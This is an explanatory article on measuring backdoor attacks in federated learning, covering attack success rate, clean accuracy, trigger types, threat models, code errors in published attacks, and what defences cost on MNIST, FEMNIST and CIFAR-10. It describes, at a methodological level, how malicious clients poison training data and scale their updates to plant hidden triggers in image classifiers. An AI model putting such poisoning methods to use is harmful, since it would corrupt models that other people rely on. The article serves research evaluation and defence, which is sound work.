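# Measuring backdoor attacks in federated learning: attack success rate, clean accuracy and the MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks

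## How a federated backdoor experiment works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changed copy to a central server, which combines the copies. The server never sees the records, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A dishonest client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the finished model misclassify inputs carrying a chosen mark (the trigger) but handle other inputs normally. Researchers study such attacks in simulation and report two percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly.

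### Clients, rounds and averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current global model to a random fraction of the clients. Each selected client trains the model with ordinary gradient descent for one or more passes over its own data, then returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models to produce the global model for the next round.

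In every federated round, all clients start training from the same weights, which makes averaging their trained networks more likely to work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, the resulting model performed poorly. When both classifiers started from the same weights, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either classifier alone.

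The averaging rule goes by the name FedAvg. Let w stand for the weights of the global model at the start of a round, wᵢ for the weights that client i returns, nᵢ for the number of training examples client i holds, and N for the total over the selected clients. Then

w(next) = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · (wᵢ − w)

The difference wᵢ − w is client i's update, and a client with more data pulls the model harder. Much of the backdoor literature uses another version, which gives each of the m selected clients the same weight:

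w(next) = w + η · (1/m) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − w)

Here η is the server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. At η = 1, the new model is the plain average of the returned models.

Suppose nine clients in a round hold 500 images each and the tenth holds 1,500. Weighting updates by dataset size gives the tenth client 25% of the influence, while equal weighting gives it 10%. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite that runs published attacks and defences under common settings, uses equal weights because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. It reports that published attack papers are divided between the two methods, and that papers in both groups call their baseline FedAvg.

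### Backdoors and their origin

Researchers studied backdoor attacks before applying them to federated learning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network and accepts it if it scores well enough on images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass that check but misbehave on inputs carrying a trigger. Gu and colleagues worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added falsely labelled copies of digits to the training set, with one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had checked that this corner is dark in every unaltered digit, so no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident. They then measured error separately on clean and triggered images. In the runs that used a single bright pixel and one false label, clean error rose by at most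 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of triggered images received the attacker's label.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) applied the attack to training across many clients. A client that only trained on mislabelled images achieved little, because averaging with honest updates cancelled most of its contribution and later training soon erased the rest. When the client also enlarged its update before sending it, accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% after a single poisoned round, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. The backdoor accuracy was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs, so it measures something different from an ASR computed over thousands of separate test images.

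Untargeted attacks, also called Byzantine attacks, try to make the model worse at everything. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) describes them as aiming at almost all clients and test inputs, while a backdoor targets only samples with the trigger. Because its aim is narrower, a backdoor may need fewer malicious clients, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), and defences built against untargeted attacks often fail to stop it. Experimenters can measure an untargeted attack by the fall in ordinary accuracy, but a successful backdoor may leave that accuracy unchanged, so they need a second test set of triggered inputs to detect it.

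### Triggers

How the experimenter builds that second test set depends on the trigger. The simplest trigger is a fixed patch, the same small block of pixels on every poisoned image. Dao and colleagues use a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and 4 by 4 on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The experimenter tests the backdoor by stamping the patch onto ordinary test images.

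A blended trigger spreads a pattern over the whole picture instead. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes mixing a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random pattern into photographs of faces. With the random pattern, 115 poisoned samples were enough for an ASR above 97%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same as usual. Those experiments used one centrally trained model, but a federated client can poison its data in the same way.

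Semantic triggers are features of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model classify green cars as birds, and the attack works on unaltered pictures of green cars. Such attacks are harder to measure because images with the trigger can be scarce. They found only 30 green cars in CIFAR-10. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes how to create semantic triggers on demand by using an image-editing model to add a realistic attribute, such as black sunglasses on a person, to an existing photograph.

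Edge-case backdoors use inputs that are genuine but rare. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) define an edge-case set as one where each input has probability at most p under the data distribution, for some small p. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The standard datasets contain no such images, so the experimenter has to collect a separate test set.

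A distributed trigger is a patch cut into fragments. Each malicious client trains on images with its own fragment, and the test images carry the whole patch. To compare it fairly with a fixed patch, the two triggers must have the same total number of pixels, a condition Dao and colleagues enforced.

To make an optimised trigger, the attacker uses the current global model to compute a pattern that already resembles features of the target class. Two common attacks of this kind are A3FL, which optimises a patch, and IBA, which trains a second network to generate the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Dao and colleagues, ASR under optimised triggers was as high as 60% before the attacker had poisoned any local model. A high ASR for such an attack therefore partly reflects a weakness the model already had, which can be measured only with a clean-model baseline, the ASR of a model that nobody poisoned.

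### What the attacker controls

Every experiment assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Wang and colleagues distinguish two. In the black-box model, the attacker replaces the data on a compromised client, which then trains on it in the normal way. In the white-box model, the attacker can send the server any model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe this stronger attacker in more detail. It controls the client's local data, its training procedure, including the learning rate and number of passes, and the weights it submits, and can change any of these from round to round. It does not control the server's averaging or the training of honest clients.

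An ASR is hard to interpret unless we know whether the attacker fully controlled the compromised clients or could only poison their data. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker with full control of 1% of the clients reached the same backdoor accuracy as one who could only poison data on 20%. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, full control of 8 clients was as effective as data poisoning on 400.

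Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that some attacks need 20% to 50% of all clients to remain effective. They argue that breaking into that many devices is expensive and that a small percentage is more realistic.

### From a split dataset to a results table

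A typical experiment simulates the server and all the clients on a few graphics processors instead of using real phones, and divides a public dataset among the clients. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Dao and colleagues is a good example, partly because its setup (100 clients, 10 per round, 20 poisoned images in a batch of 64) originated with Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and truck. Dao and colleagues divide the training images among 100 clients, with at most 500 each, and draw the class mix from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α sets how uneven the split is, and is the first choice that can change the result. They use α = 0.5, as do several attack papers, while other attack papers use 0.9 and one defence paper uses 0.2.

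Next they train a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 2,000 rounds with no attacker present, until it settles at a clean accuracy of 74.01%. The attack begins at round 2,001. Starting late is a design choice that tends to favour the attacker. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) reports that injecting a backdoor early on CIFAR-10 slowed the growth of accuracy and lowered ASR. Its experiments therefore start at round 314 on that dataset and at round 2 on MNIST. The paper's explanation is that honest updates increasingly cancel one another as the model converges, and so disturb the backdoor less.

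Ten of the 100 clients are malicious. The experimenter chooses this number and decides whether the malicious clients share one dataset, as in several earlier papers, or hold different ones, as Dao and colleagues prefer. The effectiveness of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed for durability, depended on whether the dataset was shared.

In each round the server draws 10 clients at random. On average one of them is malicious, but about a third of rounds should contain no malicious clients. Other experimenters choose the rounds in which the attacker takes part, which removes this randomness.

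A selected malicious client stamps the patch on 20 of every 64 images in a training batch and relabels them with the target class. The other 44 keep their correct labels, which helps the network learn the backdoor without losing its main task. If one client in ten is malicious and all hold equal amounts of data, roughly 3% of the images used in that round are poisoned. Experimenters must choose the poisoned share, the size of the patch, the client's learning rate and its number of passes over the data. The order of operations in the code also matters. A real trigger would be in the picture before the software rescales the pixel values, but Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add it afterwards.

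The server then averages the ten updates, weighting them equally in this case. In the tests, a higher server learning rate made ASR rise faster during the attack and fall faster once it stopped. At a low rate of 0.1, the backdoor took hold more slowly but lasted longer.

The attack window lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack. During these rounds, the experimenter tests the global model on the 10,000 clean test images to measure clean accuracy and on triggered images to measure ASR. If the trigger is a patch, the experimenter usually stamps it on the 9,000 test images that do not already belong to the target class.

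The experiment produces a curve of ASR over 600 rounds, which Dao and colleagues summarise with three numbers: the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, the highest ASR in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds that ASR stays above 50% after the attack stops. Their results on CIFAR-10, with plain FedAvg and no defence, were as follows.

| Trigger | Average ASR, last 30 attack rounds (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
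|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 |
| Distributed patch | 37.8 | 46.1 | 0 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9 | 98.2 | 299 |
| Generated trigger (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 299 |

For the same run, reporting only the peak would give the fixed patch a score 12 points higher than reporting the average. Edge-case images have a lifespan of zero because their ASR hovered below the 50% threshold, averaging 46.6% at the end of the attack. The zero therefore doesn't show how quickly the backdoor faded. The longest lifespan, 299, is about as long as the experimenters kept measuring, so the two optimised triggers may have lasted much longer.

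## Attack success rate: what is counted and over which images

The patch and edge-case ASRs in the table above were measured on different sets of test images, so they are not directly comparable. Even for one kind of trigger, papers differ on which images they count. These choices can change the same model's ASR by several percentage points, and sometimes by tens of points.

### The formula

*BadFU* (2025), a paper on backdoors that activate when a server makes a model unlearn some of its training data, gives the definition in full. In slightly simplified notation:

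ASR = (number of images x in D′ with f(x ⊕ τ) = t) / (number of images in D′)

Here f is the model, t is the target class, and x ⊕ τ is the image x with the trigger τ applied. D′ contains every test image whose true class is not t.

The model f is normally the global model, but a malicious client also has a local copy, and the ASR of the two can differ widely. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) plots both for its own attack and for an earlier one, CerP. Both attacks reached 100% on the local model, but only A3FL also scored high on the global one. The global model changes every round, so papers also have to choose which rounds to report. *FedBAP* (2025), for example, reports the average and the best ASR over the last 20 rounds. In personalised federated learning, each client has its own model, and the reported ASR is an average over them.

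The trigger function ⊕ fixes the position, size and strength of the trigger. Experimenters usually test with the trigger they trained on, a convention that Shokri Kalisa (2023) questioned in a Delft thesis on trigger intensity. An attacker who poisons with a faint pattern could use a stronger one later, so an ASR applies only to the trigger strength used in the test. A3FL optimises its trigger and recomputes it whenever a selected malicious client trains, so the tester also has to decide which version to stamp on the test images.

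Many papers define ASR in words and leave the set D′ unclear. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes it as the proportion of backdoored inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. *Beyond Corner Patches* defines it as the fraction of triggered test inputs "misclassified" as the target label. Under that wording, an image from the target class never counts as a success, because the target label is its correct label. If such images stay in the denominator, a perfect backdoor on CIFAR-10 scores only 90%.

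### Images already in the target class

Including images that already belong to the target class inflates the attack success rate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them in the target class. Suppose the model classifies 90% of those 1,000 correctly with or without the trigger. If the experimenter stamps the trigger on all 10,000 images and counts every prediction of the target class as a successful attack, the total includes 900 correct classifications.

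With a true ASR of 2%, the backdoor flips 180 of the 9,000 other images. Adding the 900 gives 1,080 out of 10,000, and the paper reports 10.8%. A true ASR of 50% becomes 54%, because 4,500 plus 900 is 5,400. In general, under these assumptions:

reported ASR = 0.9 × true ASR + 9 percentage points

The inflation is 9 points when the backdoor does nothing and disappears when the true ASR is 90%, so it distorts tests of defences more than tests of strong attacks. If one defence cuts the true ASR to 1% and another cuts it to 4%, the true rates differ by a factor of four, but the inflated figures would be 9.9% and 12.6%, and readers might think the defences work equally well. The inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows. If a test set had 62 classes of equal size, as many as FEMNIST has, the same mistake would add about 1.5 points.

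A results table sometimes shows whether the ASR includes images that already belong to the target class. Dao and colleagues report an ASR of 0.8% for a single-round patch attack on CIFAR-10 when the server uses a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. If they had counted target-class images, a model that still recognised that class could not have scored so low, so they evidently left those images out.

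### One source class or all of them

Most federated experiments use an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger should make the model assign an image of any class to the target class. In a one-to-one attack, only images from one source class should change label. *SPA* (2025) describes a one-to-one test on CIFAR-10 in which only images of dogs (class 5) carry the trigger and the target is aeroplanes (class 0). The attack success rate is then measured over 1,000 test images instead of 9,000. Neurotoxin's evaluation was also one-to-one, from class 5 to class 2, and Dao and colleagues give this as one reason why its results differ from those of other attacks.

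When all classes have the same number of test images, an all-to-one ASR is the plain average of the nine source-class ASRs. A backdoor that works on every image from eight classes but on only 10% of dogs has an all-to-one ASR of 90%, while testing the same model on dogs alone would give 10%. A confusion matrix, which lists how many images of each true class receive each label, would show both results. The choice of source and target classes also affects how much ordinary mistakes raise the ASR, since image classifiers confuse cats and dogs more readily than dogs and aeroplanes.

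A third design is the all-to-all attack. *DeepSweep* (2020), a framework for evaluating backdoor defences on centrally trained networks, includes a version of BadNets in which a triggered image of class i should receive label i + 1. No image starts in its own target class, so no images need to be excluded. The model has to recognise the original class before it can shift the label, so ASR can hardly rise above the model's accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, an all-to-all ASR of 80% is close to the maximum, while an all-to-one attack on the same model could still reach 100%.

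### What an unpoisoned model scores

An unpoisoned model still assigns some triggered images to the target class by mistake. The clean CIFAR-10 model of Dao and colleagues misclassified about 26% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive 2.9% of the images from other classes, so a patch with no effect would have an ASR of 2.9%. Real errors are less even, so the baseline depends on the target class and must be measured. In the single-round experiment, the ASR under norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, was 0.0%. Explaining why this is well below the rough estimate would require a baseline for the same patch and target class.

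*Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of poisoning when clients jointly fine-tune an image classifier, does report such a baseline, which it calls the "background rate". The attack tries to make the model label triggered images as donuts, and the test set has 4,500 images of other things. When 6.8% of all training samples carried the trigger, plain FedAvg ended with an ASR of 21.87%. Under FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares client updates with one computed from its own trusted data, the ASR was 1.76%, or 79 images. A remnant this small may be a weakened backdoor or ordinary error, and subtracting the background rate helps distinguish the two.

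For optimised triggers the baseline can be very high, up to 60% in the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier. Dao and colleagues call these triggers universal adversarial perturbations, meaning that the same alteration makes an honestly trained model misclassify many different inputs.

A high baseline is unsurprising because the attacker fits the trigger to the current global model. A3FL also requires the trigger to work on a copy of the model trained to ignore it. The search for a trigger changes only the input, and every selected client receives the global model, so a client could compute such a trigger and exploit it without sending a poisoned update.

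A backdoor, in the sense used so far, is something training puts into the weights, so whether the result counts as one depends on what the poisoning adds. A trigger with a 60% ASR before poisoning gives the attacker an adversarial example. If the same trigger reaches 100% after poisoning, the attacker has both an adversarial example and a backdoor, and the ASR alone doesn't separate their effects.

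Wang and colleagues proved a link between adversarial examples and backdoors that holds under a condition on the network's internal activations. If small changes to a set of inputs produce the attacker's labels, then some change to one layer's weights produces the same labels on the unaltered inputs and keeps the model's outputs on ordinary data correct. The size of the weight change is at most ε√n/ρ, where ε bounds the input changes, n is the number of attacked inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the inputs are at that layer. The theorem establishes that such weights exist, but it doesn't separate the part of a measured ASR due to changed weights from the part due to the altered input.

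One remedy is to report ASR minus the clean-model baseline. IBA averaged 100% at the end of the attack window, so its gain is 40 points if we take 60% as its baseline. The fixed patch averaged 58.2%, a gain of about 55 points over its rough baseline of 2.9%. By this measure, poisoning did more for the fixed patch than for IBA, even though IBA beat it in every column of the table.

That reversal is partly an artefact, because IBA had only 40 points left to gain. One can correct for the ceiling by dividing the gain by the room available:

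adjusted ASR = (ASR − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

IBA then scores 100% and the patch about 57%. Both versions are reasonable, and readers can compute either one if a paper reports the raw ASR and the baseline. The numbers here are only illustrative, because 60% is the highest value Dao and colleagues saw before poisoning, not an average.

An optimised trigger also has more than one possible baseline. The experimenter can take the final trigger, which the attacker fitted to a poisoned model, and test it on a clean model, or optimise a new trigger against the clean model and test that. The second procedure will usually produce the higher baseline. It is the better comparison for a claim that poisoning was necessary, because it measures what the attacker could achieve without poisoning. For someone who runs the model and wants to know how exposed it is, the full ASR is the relevant measure,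 because a misclassified image does the same damage however the attacker achieved it.

### Small test sets

An ASR is an estimate from a sample of images. For a true rate p and n independent test images, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, n is 9,000 and the error is negligible, but for triggers that occur in real scenes, n can be tiny and the error large.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) studied how far limits on the size of client updates protect a federated model. One of its attacks is the green-car backdoor, for which CIFAR-10 has only 30 images. If an experimenter could test on all 30 and the attack worked on 27, the ASR would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97% by Wilson's method, a standard formula that holds up in small samples. This result would be consistent with both an attack that works three times in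 four and one that almost never fails.

The actual test used even fewer images, since the attacker needs most of the 30 for training. Lycklama and colleagues held back three and made 200 altered versions of each, following Bagdasaryan and colleagues. If the 600 versions were independent, an ASR of 90% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. They aren't, because a model that fails on one crop of a photograph will probably fail on the next crop too. The test can show that the backdoor survives shifts and flips, but it has only three photographs to represent green cars in general.

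For their edge-case attack, Lycklama and colleagues use the photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that Wang and colleagues collected. They list 784 images, which is the number of training images, not test images, according to the appendix of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs, put 196 in the training set and 49 in the test set, and added copies of each rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gave 784 training images and 196 test images.

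The table gives Wilson intervals for an ASR as close to 90% as each test set allows, except in the first row, where the attack succeeds on all three images.

| Test images | Successes | 95% interval for ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 green cars, counted once each | 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 30 green cars | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 49 Southwest photographs | 44 | 78% to 96% |
| 196 images, if rotations were independent | 176 | 85% to 93% |
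| 1,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class | 900 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the target class | 8,100 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

The small test set also affects the benchmark results in the previous section. The peak ASRs that Dao and colleagues report for edge-case images on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/196 after rounding, which is consistent with their using the same 196 test images. The peak of 50.5% under plain FedAvg corresponds to 99 images, one more than the 50% threshold of 98. Because the test images come from only 49 separate photographs, a measured ASR near 50% has an interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so whether this backdoor ever crossed the threshold is largely a matter of chance. Their peak edge-case results on FEMNIST are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images.

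The ASR also changes when the experimenter repeats the whole training run with new random choices of clients and data order, and using more test images does not reduce this variation. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a comparison of defences for federated systems that detect network intrusions, reports means and standard deviations over six runs. Under FedAvg the mean ASR was 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. That is about the largest standard deviation that six values between 0 and 100% can have with this mean, so five runs must have been very close to 100% and one very close to 70%. A single run would most likely have given an ASR of about 100%, but could have given about 70%.

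The same comparison gives mean ASRs of 93.0% for FLTrust and 96.7% for a defence called RepGuard. The standard deviations across six runs are 7.0 and 4.1 points, which give 95% margins of about 7 and 4 points, so the difference between the defences could be due to chance. Results for an attack on green cars should include both a standard deviation, to show variation between runs, and an interval based on the number of images, to show the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample.

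### Why patch and semantic results are not comparable

A higher ASR doesn't by itself show that a patch trigger is a stronger attack than a semantic trigger, or vice versa. The size of the test sets is one reason, and there are several others.

The source classes differ between attacks. A patch result on CIFAR-10 usually averages over nine classes, while the green-car attack is one-to-one by construction, from cars to birds. Lycklama and colleagues call their measure "backdoor task accuracy" and define it as accuracy on a subset of the targeted images, with the attacker's labels taken as correct. The ASR formula gives the same number if D′ contains only those images, but D′ is then narrow and hand-picked. One of their digit attacks relabels 310 sevens, written by just 30 people, as ones.

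With a patch, the experimenter can also show the model the same photograph with and without the trigger and attribute any change in output to the patch. A natural feature, such as a car's green paint, doesn't allow this comparison unless someone edits the photograph. The available control is to run a clean model on the same green cars and count how many it classifies as birds. This control matters most for edge cases, because a model may well do badly on unusual inputs that no one has tampered with. *Beyond Corner Patches* gets closer to the paired comparison by adding the feature with an image editor, although its ASR then also depends on how convincing the edits are.

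Honest clients can weaken a semantic backdoor if they hold correctly labelled examples of it. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the edge-case images between the attacker and a few per cent of honest clients. The attack weakened on every task as the honest clients' share of these images grew, though it remained fairly strong when they held half. The ASR of a semantic attack therefore depends partly on how the experimenter distributed the images. Patch attacks have no equivalent setting because honest clients almost never hold images with the attacker's patch.

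ASR is measured only on inputs that contain the trigger, so it does not account for how the trigger gets there. As Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker who uses a pixel pattern needs access to the input both during training and when the model is in use. A semantic trigger, such as a Southwest plane in a photograph, requires no change to the image. A patch with an ASR of 95% may therefore be less dangerous than a semantic trigger with an ASR of 60% if the attacker can rarely place the patch. However, the semantic trigger may rarely appear where the attacker wants it.

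### Errors in the code

Everything so far assumes that each paper's code computes what the paper describes. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code of several attacks and concluded that bugs "artificially inflate their reported performance", though some of their examples are clearer than others.

Neurotoxin's evaluation used the same dataset for poisoned training and for testing. The model may therefore have trained on the same images used to measure ASR, already stamped with the trigger and given the attacker's label. It could then score well by memorizing those images, so the test would not show whether the trigger works on new ones. Overlap between training and test data can also work against the attacker. In *Federated Art Chase*, a separate attack tries to make the model label circles as donuts, but the initial model had already trained on 403 of the 500 circle images in the test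 set with their correct labels. The paper notes that it may be harder to make the model mislabel these images than unseen ones.

The code for a defence can also contain a bug. The code for the 3DFed attack miscalculates the distances between clusters of updates for DeepSight, a defence that searches for suspicious updates. Dao and colleagues found that this mistake badly weakened DeepSight's detection of malicious updates. Any ASR for 3DFed against that version of DeepSight would overstate the attack's effectiveness.

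The most common error is adding the trigger after the software has normalised the image. Software usually converts brightness to a range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Many programs then normalise each colour channel by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which are about 0.49 and 0.25 for red in CIFAR-10. A trigger patch with value 1 is at full brightness if the program adds it before normalising. If the program adds it afterwards, 1 corresponds to an original brightness of 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, which is duller than intended. A value of 3 would correspond to about 1.2, brighter than any real image can be. The error always makes the experiment unfaithful, but whether it raises or lowers ASR depends on the values in the patch.

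The complaint about A3FL is harder to accept as stated. Zhang and colleagues' objective puts no limit on pixel values, so any limit has to come from the code, which clips poisoned inputs to the range from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues call this impossible because, they say, normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. That is true of inputs rescaled to that range, but not of standardised inputs. With the mean and standard deviation above, black becomes (0 − 0.49)/0.25, or about −2.0, and full brightness becomes (1 − 0.49)/0.25, or about 2.0, so limits of −2 and 2 would be almost exactly right for the red channel. Some CIFAR-10 code uses a standard deviation nearer 0.20, which widens the valid range to about −2.4 to 2.5.

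Dao and colleagues add that A3FL became much less effective once they fixed the bug. If the original code only rescales brightness, the fix removed impossible pixel values and the earlier results were inflated. But if the code standardises its inputs, clipping them to between 0 and 1 would confine the trigger to original brightnesses from 0.49 to 0.74, a quarter of the real range, and would weaken almost any optimised patch. The correct limits are the values that black and full brightness take after the transformation, calculated separately for each colour channel. A program that adds the trigger before standardising, as Dao and colleagues recommend, can clip to 0 and 1.

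The developers of A3FL and Neurotoxin do not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. A3FL still averaged 96.9% in the CIFAR-10 runs of Dao and colleagues. Those runs presumably used the corrected code, and if so, the clipping range cannot explain most of the attack's success there.

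## Clean accuracy and what an attack or a defence costs

Even a correctly computed ASR covers only triggered images. Clean accuracy measures how the model handles ordinary ones. In the notation of the ASR formula,

clean accuracy = (number of images x in D with f(x) = y) / (number of images in D)

where y is the true label of x and D is the whole test set. Unlike D′, D includes images of the target class. Papers also call the measure main task accuracy or natural accuracy.

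An attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, write the malicious client's training objective as a sum that includes the loss on ordinary images and λ times the loss on triggered images carrying the attacker's label. A larger λ gives the backdoor more weight relative to the main task. The attacker includes the loss on ordinary images to keep the backdoor hidden. People don't want to use an inaccurate model, and a sudden fall in accuracy may lead the server's operator to investigate or restore an earlier version.

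A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low ASR. A low ASR alone is trivial to achieve, because a model that labels every picture "frog" has an ASR of zero for any other target class.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call backdoors much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs. But a perfect backdoor would not lower clean accuracy, so it would count as having no strength if damage to clean accuracy were the only measure.

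### Four measurements

An experimenter needs to measure clean accuracy in four runs to separate the drop caused by an attack from the drop caused by a defence. The figures below are invented.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 73% |
| Defence | 62% | 61% |

The attack lowers clean accuracy by one point and the defence lowers it by 12, whether or not the other is present. A paper that gave only the bottom row could truthfully report that the attack lowers accuracy by one point under its defence, but readers would not learn that the defence had already lowered it by 12 points.

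A paper that gave only the right-hand column would reveal the 12 points, but only because the attack does equal damage in both rows, which real attacks may not do. *FedGrad* (2023), which proposes a defence, tested a distributed trigger on CIFAR-10. Under attack, clean accuracy was 43.47% without the defence and 71.95% with it, while ASR fell from 69.29% to 5.78%. The defence raised accuracy by 28 points because the attack had done so much damage. Only a pair of runs without an attacker, one with the defence and one without, can show how much accuracy the same defence takes away in normal operation, and an operator bears that loss whether or not anyone attacks.

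The choice of baseline also matters when the loss in accuracy is small. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that its defence, FeRA, lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 0.58 and 1.69 points compared with undefended runs. If an attacker was active in those runs and lowered their accuracy, the loss compared with a run that had neither attack nor defence is larger.

Differences this small are also hard to distinguish from chance. At 74% accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.44 points, or a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but not the variation between training runs.

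### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Fang and Chen tested six defences without an attack. FedDF, FedRAD and FedMV refine the global model, while Bulyan, RLR and DeepSight filter or reweight what the clients send. Dao and colleagues tested a larger group, also without an attack. They trained a model from scratch under each defence and averaged clean accuracy over the last 30 rounds. The table gives both sets of results but omits some of the detection methods Dao and colleagues tested.

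| Server's method | Fang and Chen, clean accuracy (%) | Dao and colleagues, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| FedDF | 70.0 | – |
| FedRAD | 68.6 | – |
| FedMV | 63.3 | – |
| Bulyan | 61.0 | – |
| DeepSight | 64.3 | 73.7 |
| RLR | 65.6 | 27.9 |
| Norm clipping | – | 73.3 |
| Trimmed mean | – | 70.8 |
| RFA | – | 68.9 |
| Krum | – | 68.2 |
| Median | – | 54.1 |
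| FoolsGold | – | 10.2 |

The first column of results is for CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues' figures are almost certainly for CIFAR-10 too, although they do not name the dataset and print most of the figures under a heading about FEMNIST. Their clean CIFAR-10 model scored 74.01%, close to the 74.8% for FedAvg here. FoolsGold's 10.2% is also about what random guessing gives with ten classes, whereas guessing among FEMNIST's 62 classes would give less than 2%.

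Some of the lost accuracy follows from how the defences work. For each weight, the median rule uses the middle value of the clients' updates instead of their average, so it can discard what only a few clients have learned. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another, which may include honest clients with similar data. Fang and Chen observe that many such rules assume clients hold similarly distributed data, which is usually false in federated learning. They also observe that making a rule strict enough to stop a backdoor can badly slow ordinary training.

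The two studies report very different losses of clean accuracy for the defences they share, so readers can't assume that a loss measured in one paper will hold in another. RLR, which reverses the server's step for any weight where too few clients agree on the direction, lowered clean accuracy by 6 points in Fang and Chen's experiment and by 47 in that of Dao and colleagues. DeepSight lowered it by 7 points in the first and 1 in the second. Fang and Chen used 20 clients and a small network on CIFAR-10, while Dao and colleagues used 100 clients and a ResNet-18. Dao and colleagues also set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one, so RLR may have learned slowly and not finished training.

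The results for Multi-Krum, a detection method, give a rough idea of the noise. In the version that Dao and colleagues used, the server knows how many updates in each round are malicious and discards that many. Without an attack, it should discard nothing and behave exactly like FedAvg. Its false positive rate was 0.0%, but its accuracy was 72.5%, 2.3 points lower than FedAvg's. If nothing else differed between the two runs, chance can produce a gap of 2.3 points, so it could also explain the smaller losses with DeepSight (1.1 points) and norm clipping (1.5 points). The losses with Median, RLR and FoolsGold are far too large to be due to chance.

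Discarding honest updates does not always reduce accuracy much. FLAME, another detection method, had a false positive rate of 39.3% in rounds without malicious clients, and its accuracy was still 72.6%. Accuracy fell to 61.3% with BackdoorIndicator, which had a false positive rate of 99.1%. RFLBAT flagged only 7.7% of honest updates, but its accuracy was 70.7%, lower than FLAME's, so the false positive rate is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy directly.

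### When the model barely works

A low ASR is evidence of robustness only if the model can still classify images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has collapsed and gives every image the same label. Its clean accuracy is 10%, and its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. A model that guesses at random has an ASR of about 10%. The trigger has no effect in any of these cases.

*FedGrad* lists six results for FedAvg without a defence in its main comparison, and three of them combine a clean accuracy of 10.00% with an ASR of 100.0%. A model that assigns every image to the target class would get exactly these scores. The attack certainly destroyed the model, but the ASR is not evidence that it planted a working backdoor.

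In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied up to eight attackers who act independently, each with a different trigger and target class. In one experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the last attacker's trigger had an ASR of 99.30% and the other seven had 0.00%. Clean accuracy was 0.50%, or one in 200, so the model probably gave nearly every image the last attacker's label, with or without the trigger.

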